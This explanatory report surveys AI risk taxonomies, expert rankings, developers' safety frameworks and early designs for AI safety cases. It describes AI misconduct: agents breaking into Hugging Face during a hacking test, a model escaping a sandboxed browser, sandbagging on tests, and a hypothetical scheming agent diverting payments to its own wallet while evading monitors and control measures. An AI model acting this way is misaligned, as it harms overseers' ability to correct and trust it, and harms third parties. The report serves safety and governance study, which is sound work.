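All these lists include harms to individuals, but *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) covers only harms that could affect whole societies or economies, which the EU's AI Act calls systemic. Uuk and colleagues tried two sets of search terms and kept the one that returned a higher share of relevant documents (25% against 13%). Three reviewers independently screened every title and abstract, and the pool shrank from 1,781 documents to 86. These yielded 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information,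 irreversible change, power, security and warfare. A second list gives 50 sources of risk, such as biased training data and people's tendency to trust machines too much. The sorting into categories was less careful than the screening, and Uuk and colleagues describe the categories as a first version from a rapid review, with a fuller coding planned for later.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses a much simpler scheme, with three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two are defined by the cause of harm, and the third more by its scale. Job losses, for example, could result from models that nobody uses maliciously and that work exactly as their developers intended.

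### Which harms the lists share

Slattery and colleagues coded earlier taxonomies against their own 24 subdomains, which gives a common measure, though one that favours lists shaped like theirs.

| Taxonomy | Main material | Size | Subdomains covered, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Research literature | 6 areas | 13 |
| NIST, 2024 | Public consultation | 12 risks | 10 |
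| Zeng and colleagues, 2024 | Laws and company policies | 314 risk types | 11 |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 86 academic documents | 13 risks, 50 sources | 18 |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Expert review of evidence | 3 groups | 11 |

Only three subdomains appear in all five taxonomies: unfair discrimination, disinformation and surveillance at scale, and cyberattacks and weapons. The risk of AI systems having goals that conflict with human ones appears in two, Uuk's list and the International AI Safety Report. The number of categories is a poor guide to coverage. Zeng and colleagues' 314 types cover slightly more subdomains than NIST's 12 categories. The MIT coders placed none of the 314 under "AI system safety", even though "system and operational risks" is one of that taxonomy's four main branches.

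The pattern is similar across all 74 documents. Unfair discrimination is the most common subdomain, appearing in 63% of documents, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 60%, and leaks of private information and unreliable performance at 56% each. The least common are multi-agent risks, at 7%, and the welfare of AI systems themselves, at 3% (two documents). The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. When the repository launched, MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks in the others. The broadest document in the current version still lacks four subdomains.

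A developer that adopts any one of these lists will therefore probably leave out a risk that another list includes. Developers' own lists of severe risks are even shorter.

### One list's cause, another's harm

The MIT domain taxonomy lists competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and cyberattacks as separate subdomains with equal standing, though they can be stages of a single incident. For example, a company racing a competitor to release a coding model might cut its testing short and miss the model's ability to break into networks, and a criminal might then use the model to attack a hospital. This incident could count as three risks.

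Uuk and colleagues classify the race ("dangerous development races") and the talent as sources of risk, and only the attack as a risk, under "security". The EU's Code of Practice similarly separates risks from their sources. This separation is better for building a risk model, because the sources can become steps in a scenario and the risk its outcome. It also prevents a developer that has addressed one chain at three points from claiming to have addressed three risks.

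The division between sources and risks is hard to maintain. Uuk and colleagues list "governance", meaning the failure of regulation and oversight, as one of their 13 risks, and "rapid development outpacing regulation" as one of their 50 sources. Yet weak regulation harms people mostly by allowing something else to happen, such as the release of an untested model. Uuk and colleagues also treat opaque models as a source, while MIT treats them as a subdomain of harm that includes people being unable to hold anyone accountable for a decision. A patient who cannot find out why a system refused her treatment has arguably been harmed already, even if the decision was correct.

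A category can reasonably be a cause in one scenario and a harm in another. A safety case must specify which it is in the scenario at hand, and a published taxonomy can't provide that information.

### What a count of mentions measures

The percentages show what share of general surveys listed each harm. They do not rank the risks, because whether a survey lists a harm depends on fashion, on what its writers had read and on how long people have known about the problem. Researchers had documented biased algorithms years before anyone deployed large numbers of interacting AI agents, so discrimination has had more time to get into surveys. Its higher count is not evidence of whether discrimination or interaction between agents is more likely to do serious damage in 2027.

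The documents aren't independent of one another either. Three of the 74 are versions of the Weidinger taxonomy, and two are editions of the International AI Safety Report. Slattery and Uuk each co-authored the other's taxonomy, and Uuk's is one of the documents the MIT team coded. A harm that appears in all of these is therefore less well confirmed than if it appeared in the same number of independent documents.

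The taxonomies' creators mostly agree with this criticism. Slattery and colleagues say their repository could not capture how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact. Uuk and colleagues call their work purely descriptive, take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible, and list them alphabetically to avoid implying a ranking.

The MIT team replies that the domains were never meant to be mutually exclusive. AI-generated disinformation, for example, belongs under both misinformation and misuse, and the coders put each entry where it fits best. This keeps the database tidy, but it makes individual counts depend on the coders' judgment. NIST lists "information security" as a risk, yet the MIT coding shows nothing from NIST under security flaws in AI systems. The coder presumably decided that it fitted better under cyberattacks, and a second coder might have disagreed.

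The objection about unprecedented harms is harder to answer. Literature-based lists include some harms that have never happened, such as AI takeover and the suffering of conscious machines, because people have written about them. They cannot include a harm nobody has described, or one described only in an incident log or a specialist paper that the search excluded. The MIT team's remedy is to review new documents twice a year. This shortens the delay before a new harm is listed, but somebody still has to notice the harm, write a general taxonomy that includes it and get that taxonomy into the database.

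The growth of the MIT database is one piece of evidence that the lists are more complete than this suggests. The database more than doubled in size between launch and March 2026, and the team needed only one new subdomain. If large areas of harm were missing, one might expect the new documents to have forced more changes. The evidence is limited, because the new documents came from the same kind of literature and coders with an established scheme tend to fit new entries into it. About 13% of the entries have no domain code because they were too vague or did not describe a risk.

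Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews and to structure safety cases. That seems right if developers must write either a scenario or a reason for exclusion beside every item, so that a reviewer can challenge the reasons. Even then, a completed checklist would not show that the list covers every harm. Researchers can likewise use the categories to look for gaps in regulation. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, CSET's notice of an April 2026 update, describes how MIT researchers used the Georgetown University centre's collection to sort more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents by the risks they cover.

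### Asking experts to rank the categories

Counting mentions cannot show which risks matter most, so some of the same researchers asked experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated the 24 MIT subdomains over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings.

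The experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, for risks in their own field. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. In the main scenario, governments and companies carry on as they are and add no new safeguards against AI risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity and the share of documents in the MIT database that mention each one.

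| Risk | Documents that mention it | Average severity (1 to 5) | Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 60% | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 37% | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The risks mentioned most often are not necessarily those expected to be most severe. Competitive dynamics makes up only 1% of the database's entries but ties for first in the table, while unfair discrimination, the most frequently mentioned harm, is not in the top five. The order within the table means little because the averages are almost identical and the margins of error on the probabilities are wide (about 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities).

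The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They thought that if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures, five risks would stay above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Even with those measures, they expected none of the 24 to fall below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against taking these estimates as real-world frequencies. The estimates are high partly because the definition of catastrophe is broad. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would qualify, so an expert who put false information at 13% may have been thinking only of financial losses. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much larger death tolls, such as 800 million, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The experts may also have pictured different policies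 when they read "cost-effective" measures, so the gap between the two scenarios is only a rough guide to what safeguards would achieve.

The same disaster could fall under dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and cyberattacks and weapons, so the chance that at least one of the three leads to catastrophe depends on how often they coincide. It would be about 21.5%, the highest of the three figures, if they always coincided, and about 59%, the sum, if they never did. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, but they expect the outcomes to be correlated, so on these estimates the chance is somewhere in between.

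The order changed when all the experts, whatever their speciality, chose the three risks that worried them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first with 27%, and no other risk reached 25%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be swayed by prominent risks outside their field, or may care about things that the severity scale does not measure. The scale had no entry for harm to AI systems, for example. The experts struggled to apply it to AI welfare, and the researchers left that risk out of the main comparison.

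## The shorter risk lists in developers' safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI tracks three categories of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Most other developers' lists are about as short. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, and the same three risks come up most often. Discrimination, the risk mentioned most often in research documents, appears in only two of the twelve frameworks, Cohere's and Nvidia's.

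METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them.

Developers' safety frameworks list fewer risks than research taxonomies in large part because adding a risk takes a developer more work than it takes a researcher, who can add a row to a table. The developer has to work out how the harm could happen, build tests for it, run them before each major release and have safeguards ready in case a model scores too high. Developers still need a rule for deciding which risks deserve that effort.

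### OpenAI's five criteria

Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework.

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
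- **Net new:** the same people could not have achieved the same result, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the event has happened.

Biological weapons meet all five criteria. A model could help someone with basic training in biology solve the laboratory problems that would otherwise stop them from releasing a known pathogen. OpenAI can measure this help with tests that cover five stages, from the first idea to the release. An outbreak could kill thousands. The help is net new if the person would have failed with a search engine and textbooks in 2021, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.

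Political persuasion is harder to classify. A campaign could plausibly use a model to hold private, personalised conversations with millions of voters, and so narrowly win an election it would otherwise have lost. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts people's stated opinions, but it is harder to measure how many votes it changes. The risk might count as net new because, although campaigns have always tried to persuade people, none in 2021 could afford a long private conversation with every voter. It probably fails on severity, because a swung election need not kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's definition does not include damage to democracy itself, which the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues could rate as catastrophic. The harm would also build up over months, and voters could usually reverse the result at the next election.

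OpenAI has not published its own reasoning in this much detail. When it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that the risks did not fit the framework's criteria and that many of them needed a response from society as a whole. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

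In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. In the first version of the framework, the highest level for persuasion described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. Mowshowitz doubts that any response by society could cope with such a model, and argues that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. His objection is strongest against the severity criterion, because a model that could persuade almost anyone could presumably persuade people to start a war, even if an ordinary influence campaign may not be severe enough to meet the criterion.

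The measurability criterion can exclude very severe harms too. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI now lists these weapons as a "Research Category", along with risks such as self-replication and deliberate underperformance in tests. It promises to study these risks but has not set High and Critical thresholds for them. Persuasion is not a Research Category either.

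### How a category leads to safeguards

For each tracked category, OpenAI writes risk scenarios and identifies the abilities a model would need to make them significantly more likely. These abilities become capability thresholds at two levels: "High", where a model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", where it could open an unprecedented one.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so "by automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or else "by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The Critical level has two alternative conditions, and both involve well-defended ("hardened") systems:

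- With tools, the model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", meaning attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. It must manage this "without human intervention" and in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- When a user supplies "only a high level desired goal", it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

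Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be good enough.

Suppose OpenAI decides in advance that solving 60% of a set of hacking exercises would indicate High capability, and a new model solves 70%. The result goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders. The group treats the score as evidence and can either declare the threshold crossed or ask for a deeper investigation, for example by outside experts. If the group declares the threshold crossed, staff write a second report that matches each route to harm with a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguard works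 and assesses the residual risk. The group then makes a recommendation, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### Four developers compared

The table lists the risks that four developers cover and their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the category that allows the closest comparison. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The entries for Google DeepMind and Microsoft come from METR and describe the companies' frameworks as of December 2025.

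| Developer | Risks covered | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | **High:** gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Include chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | **Non-novel weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use one. **Novel weapons:** substitutes for the scarce experts needed to develop one |
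| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment | **Uplift level 1:** helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Microsoft | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy | **High:** meaningfully helps a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or an expert with a novel one. **Critical:** significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person, or helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat |

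All four measure uplift, but against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, compares it with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because each new model may be only slightly more helpful than the one before. If a developer compared every model with its predecessor, many small increases could add up to a large risk without any model crossing the threshold.

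The developers also disagree about how much automated research is dangerous. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' normal progress, so a usual ninefold yearly gain in effective computing power would become 81-fold (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months. If AI doubled the pace at both companies, Anthropic could be over its threshold while OpenAI was still below Critical.

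The frameworks also differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, it rewrote its framework to introduce risk reports and to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For non-novel weapons, for instance, it will maintain its existing filters and security. It recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but says it can't guarantee that it will always meet this standard itself.

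### Should the lists be longer?

A short list allows a developer to attach consequences to each entry. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. A developer can apply such a condition only if it can tell when a model has met it, and no test of a model could show that competition between companies had become dangerous. OpenAI also argues that its other safety work covers less severe harms, and that a high bar keeps attention on the worst ones.

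The disadvantage is that selection depends on the kind of harm as well as its size. If people gradually lost the ability to make decisions without consulting a chatbot, nobody would feel the harm immediately and society could in principle reverse it, so the risk would fail OpenAI's fifth criterion however many people it affected. Of the five risks that experts rated most severe in Saeri and colleagues' study, OpenAI's list covers dangerous capabilities as well as cyberattacks and weapons, but not competition, the centralisation of power or false information. A developer could reasonably leave these last three to governments, but it should then say that its framework covers only the severe risks it can test for.

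Developers also choose their own lists and judge their own models. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman considered the 2025 version better structured than the first but not much of a commitment, because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The staff who make these assessments also depend on the company. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

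Whether a list includes persuasion depends largely on who makes it. Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation, and the EU's Code of Practice makes it one of four compulsory categories. OpenAI also has a risk tier for it, but in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the Code's four categories.

### Did developers recognise the thresholds in time?

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had no monitoring on the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms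 that the company's monitoring did not cover every training and test run in which models used tools.

The framework was poorly suited to this incident. OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical, the level at which it must have full safeguards during development. At the High level, the safeguards against a misbehaving model apply to large-scale internal deployment, which does not clearly include testing an unreleased model. The break-in also fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, though it was a clear warning that worse could happen.

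OpenAI reached the Critical threshold soon afterwards with a different model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra then scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but some of them may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI announced the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and the model's release two days later in *Safety overview* (2026).

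OpenAI therefore recognized before release that Astra had reached the threshold, early enough to add safeguards and restrict the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It was less well prepared during development. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. It paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work. The framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level. OpenAI could reply that in August it only suspected Astra was Critical, and that by September it had described the safeguards it needed. That reading is defensible, though OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written itself.

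On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage of development, but the company had apparently not published a replacement framework by early December. The April 2025 version thus remained in force after the event, although the revision was supposed to come first.

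Anthropic had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which was sensible given that tests no longer gave a clear answer. Later that month its new policy set the much higher threshold for automated research described above, though the policy's separate threshold for misaligned systems covers some of the same danger. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so outsiders can see what has changed, but it explains less about why. When it revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, it wrote in the published summary only that the new wording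 would "better track the threat model of concern".

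## The first designs for AI safety cases, 2024 and 2025

Even with capability thresholds, somebody has to argue that a model below a threshold is safe, or that a model above one has good enough safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out an early and influential method for writing such arguments. Over the next 14 months, other researchers worked out particular kinds of argument in more detail. All these designs use hypothetical models and evidence, because their purpose was to find out what a developer would have to show.

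### A method in six steps

Clymer and colleagues adapted their method from the way engineers analyse failures in other industries.

1. **Describe the system and the decision.** The system includes the models, other software and the staff who review flagged outputs. The decision might be to give 1,000 test users access through a chat window.
2. **List the unacceptable outcomes.** "The AI won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the developer replaces it with specific claims, such as that no copy of the model will leave the company's servers.
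3. **Justify the assumptions about the setting.** Whether outsiders can steal the model depends on the company's security, which auditors can test by trying to break in.
4. **Divide the system into small parts.** One part might be a single copy of the model and the filter that checks its outputs.
5. **Estimate the risk from each part on its own.**
6. **Estimate the risk from parts acting together.** Thousands of copies might launch cyberattacks at once, before anyone could respond. Copies that help to run hospitals and power grids might threaten to stop working.

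For step five, Clymer and colleagues reject the obvious formula, which treats the parts as independent. If each of n parts has a probability p of causing an unacceptable outcome, that formula puts the chance that at least one does at 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 39% for 500 parts with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each. One reason they reject it is that developers would react to a failed attempt. If a model keeps trying and the developer shuts everything down as soon as it catches an attempt, the risk is the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one, which is P(success) ÷ (P(success) + P(caught)). If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 49% chance of detection, and otherwise fails unnoticed, the risk is 2%. The true figure could be higher, because a model can learn from failures that nobody noticed.

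Clymer and colleagues also wanted regulators to read a "risk case" beside each safety case. It is a separate document, unlike Haddon-Cave's risk case, and in it outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. The regulator would hear both sides, as in a trial. This directly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, but it works only if somebody pays the opposing experts as much as the developer pays its own.

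### The four kinds of argument

In steps five and six, the developer needs reasons why the AI will not cause the unacceptable outcomes. Clymer and colleagues sort these reasons into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

The simplest argument is inability, which holds that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. To support it, a red team lists the ways in which people or the model itself might cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that any model capable of causing the harm could also do. The model must fail these tasks even after engineers have trained it on human demonstrations of them, and it must remain incapable for as long as it is in use. One success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote a poor prompt. Developers can compensate by testing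 easier versions of each task, since a model that can't exploit a well-known flaw in an undefended machine is probably far from being able to break into a hospital's network.

Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as strong and practical, but expected them to stop working early as models improve. They reasoned that a model able to do half the mental work in a large economy, by value, would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough online to pay for more copies of itself.

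A control argument starts from the premise that the model could cause the harm if left unrestricted. It relies on tests in which a red team tries to defeat the restrictions, and it fails once a model can think of ways around them that the red team missed.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but argues that it would not. The developer needs evidence that the model behaves well under determined attempts to make it misbehave, and a reason to expect the same after release. The second is harder to provide because users will send far more requests than testers did, including rare ones that trigger bad behaviour, and because a model might behave well only until it sees a real opportunity to misbehave. One remedy is to have other models check its work. If a model and two independent checkers each fail once in 1,000 cases, all three fail together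 once in a billion. But if the same trick works on all of them, they could fail together as often as once in 1,000, so the developer has to find and exclude every shared cause of failure. The argument also weakens once models produce work that people can't judge, such as a thousand pages of technical research, because nobody can then tell whether the model behaved well in the test.

Under deference, the developer relies on AI advisers' judgment that another system is safe. Their judgment must be at least as good as that of the human experts they replace, and they must report it honestly. Developers could test the advisers' competence on problems with known answers, but would need a trustworthiness argument to show that they are honest. Deference therefore has the same weaknesses as that argument, and it is most useful where people can't check the answer. Clymer and colleagues suggest that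 trusted systems could help develop slightly more capable ones, so that no single step is too large to check, though an early mistake could still pass from one generation to the next.

They expected developers to rely on the four in this order as models improved. None of the 16 example arguments they rated got full marks for practicality, strength and suitability for very capable systems.

### A hospital attack, from top claim to test result

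In November 2024 Goemans and colleagues published *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, which sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks as a template that developers can fill in. They count health services as critical national infrastructure, so the template covers the hospital example. With invented test results, the argument is as follows.

1. **Top claim:** releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
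2. **Types of attack:** the model creates no such risk through conventional attacks or through new kinds of attack.
3. **Risk scenario:** the model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in a hospital's network.
4. **Proxy tasks:** it cannot do so in two sets of exercises, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them.
5. **Test result:** apprentices without the model solve 40% of the exercises, and non-experts with it solve 22%.
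6. **Full ability:** the testers drew out everything the model can do, so 22% is not an underestimate.

The non-expert might be a data analyst with several weeks and up to $1,000 to spend, and the apprentice has one to three years' experience in security. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to start with the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They chose not to put a number on acceptable risk because it would have implied more precision than the methods of the time allowed.

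Exercises cannot cover attacks that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on the developer to watch for new attacks after release, revise the case and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters: the harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, and the company has a financial reason not to withdraw its product.

The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden string of text, so a computer can mark the answers. Developers may need several test set-ups. In one, volunteers chat with the model. In another, the model works alone as an agent with software tools, because an attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent and get more out of it than from a chat.

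A low score could mean that the testers did not try hard enough. They should refine the prompts, add tools and train the model on worked solutions until further effort brings little improvement, and let independent reviewers read the transcripts. Even then, a hostile state may have better training data than the testers. The model could also have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Training on worked solutions helps here too, since a model would have to resist the training to keep failing. But the score could still understate the model's ability, because the solutions might teach it a worse method than one it could have found itself.

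The weakest step for the hospital is from the exercises to the real network, between points 3 and 4. A criminal who tricks a nurse into revealing her password doesn't need to find a software flaw. The template treats such deception as a separate scenario, so a model could pass each scenario and still give useful help with an attack that combines them. The pass mark depends on how well volunteers do in a trial, and volunteers don't have a criminal's motives. Goemans and colleagues accept that the lack of reliable data on uplift makes an inability case less credible. Their definition of uplift also covers only skill, so it would not count a gang that uses the model to attack 50 hospitals instead of five. They leave this gap for later research. With more money and time, testers can get better at drawing out the model's ability, but repairing the weakest step would require finding out how well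 exercises predict real attacks.

### When the model itself is the attacker

In the template, the attacker is assumed to be a human who uses the model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that is itself the attacker. It defines scheming as the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Such a model could cause harm before release, for example by tampering with its successor's training data while helping with research inside the company.

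Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into three probabilities, which the developer multiplies: that the model can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that its scheming, if it happens, causes an unacceptable outcome. With invented figures of 50%, 10% and 2%, the risk is 1 in 1,000. They warn that real estimates would very likely be badly calibrated, but the breakdown shows which probability each argument is supposed to reduce.

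A model's inability can reduce two of these probabilities. The first is low if the model can't scheme. To scheme, it would have to realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, and then play along, evade the oversight or try to change the overseer's mind. Balesni and colleagues distinguish models that can do this only in plain text, models that can disguise it in their outputs, and models that can do it without writing anything down. The third probability is low if the model can scheme but is too weak to do damage. To show this, the developer has to test for abilities that misuse tests usually leave out, such as faking research results or persuading a powerful official to take extreme action.

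A developer can usually address concerns about sandbagging, where a model fails a test on purpose, by showing that the model is incapable of scheming. This argument is circular for the scheming tests themselves, because a model that deliberately failed them would look incapable of scheming. One partial check is to compare a series of models of increasing size. If scores on dangerous tasks rise steadily and then drop for the largest model, the developer should investigate.

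In the worked example, an AI company uses an agent to prepare training data for its business customers. The agent can do tasks that take a research engineer six to eight hours, a level that Balesni and colleagues expected by early 2026. In the attack they imagine, the agent is preparing data for a model that copies invoices into spreadsheets. It replaces a few of the payment addresses with that of a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, so that the customer's model later misdirects money. In the invented test results, the agent does well on most tests of open scheming and shows some ability to disguise its scheming. When testers tell it to carry out the wallet attack, it succeeds about half the time. Both inability arguments fail, so the case has to rest mainly on restrictions around the agent.

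Balesni and colleagues accept evidence about the agent's intentions only as extra support. In the paper's example, testers give the agent 1,000 fake opportunities to misbehave, and it acts safely in 99.9% of them. The paper explains that this is weak evidence because a scheming model might take only one real opportunity in 10,000. Such a model would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but would misbehave roughly 100 times in a million real opportunities.

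### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

An inability argument does not work for a model that gives dangerous help when its safeguards are off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore plans to use an inability case first, then a case based on safeguards once a model has the dangerous ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a safeguards case could produce a numerical estimate of risk.

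Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A paid red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. A separate team measures how much time an attacker would lose each time the developer closed their account.

The developer puts these times into a model of the attackers. It multiplies the number of attempts per year by the average damage from a success and by the average probability of success. That average depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying:

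risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers spend. Safeguards lower p(t) because an attacker has to spend extra time evading them to reach the same chance of success.

Suppose 100 people a year try to attack a hospital. Half give up after four weeks and half after 12. The safeguards add eight weeks to work that would otherwise take four, so an attacker who spends 12 weeks has only the chance of success he would have had after four weeks without them.

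| Situation | Chance of success after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 4% | 2.5 |
| Model without safeguards | 10% | 40% | 25 |
| Model with safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6 |

These invented figures give an uplift of 3.5 attacks a year (6 − 2.5). If the developer had set its limit at five, it could release the model.

The developer keeps estimating the risk after release. The red team continues to look for weaknesses, including tricks that circulate online, and the developer promises to fix a problem or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a trick that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers who had just begun still had a lot of work to do.

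A month is a reasonable delay for a plot to make a biological weapon, which might take a novice many months. It could be far too long for a hospital attack that takes days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts, although more people might try if they heard about a trick that defeats the safeguards. The design's main advantage over a red-teaming report alone is that readers can change an assumption and see how much it affects the result.

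### Training a model to be honest

All the designs above rely on tests that people can grade. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) plan for a model that is slightly better than humans at AI research and whose work its developers can no longer easily judge. They worry that the model might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results.

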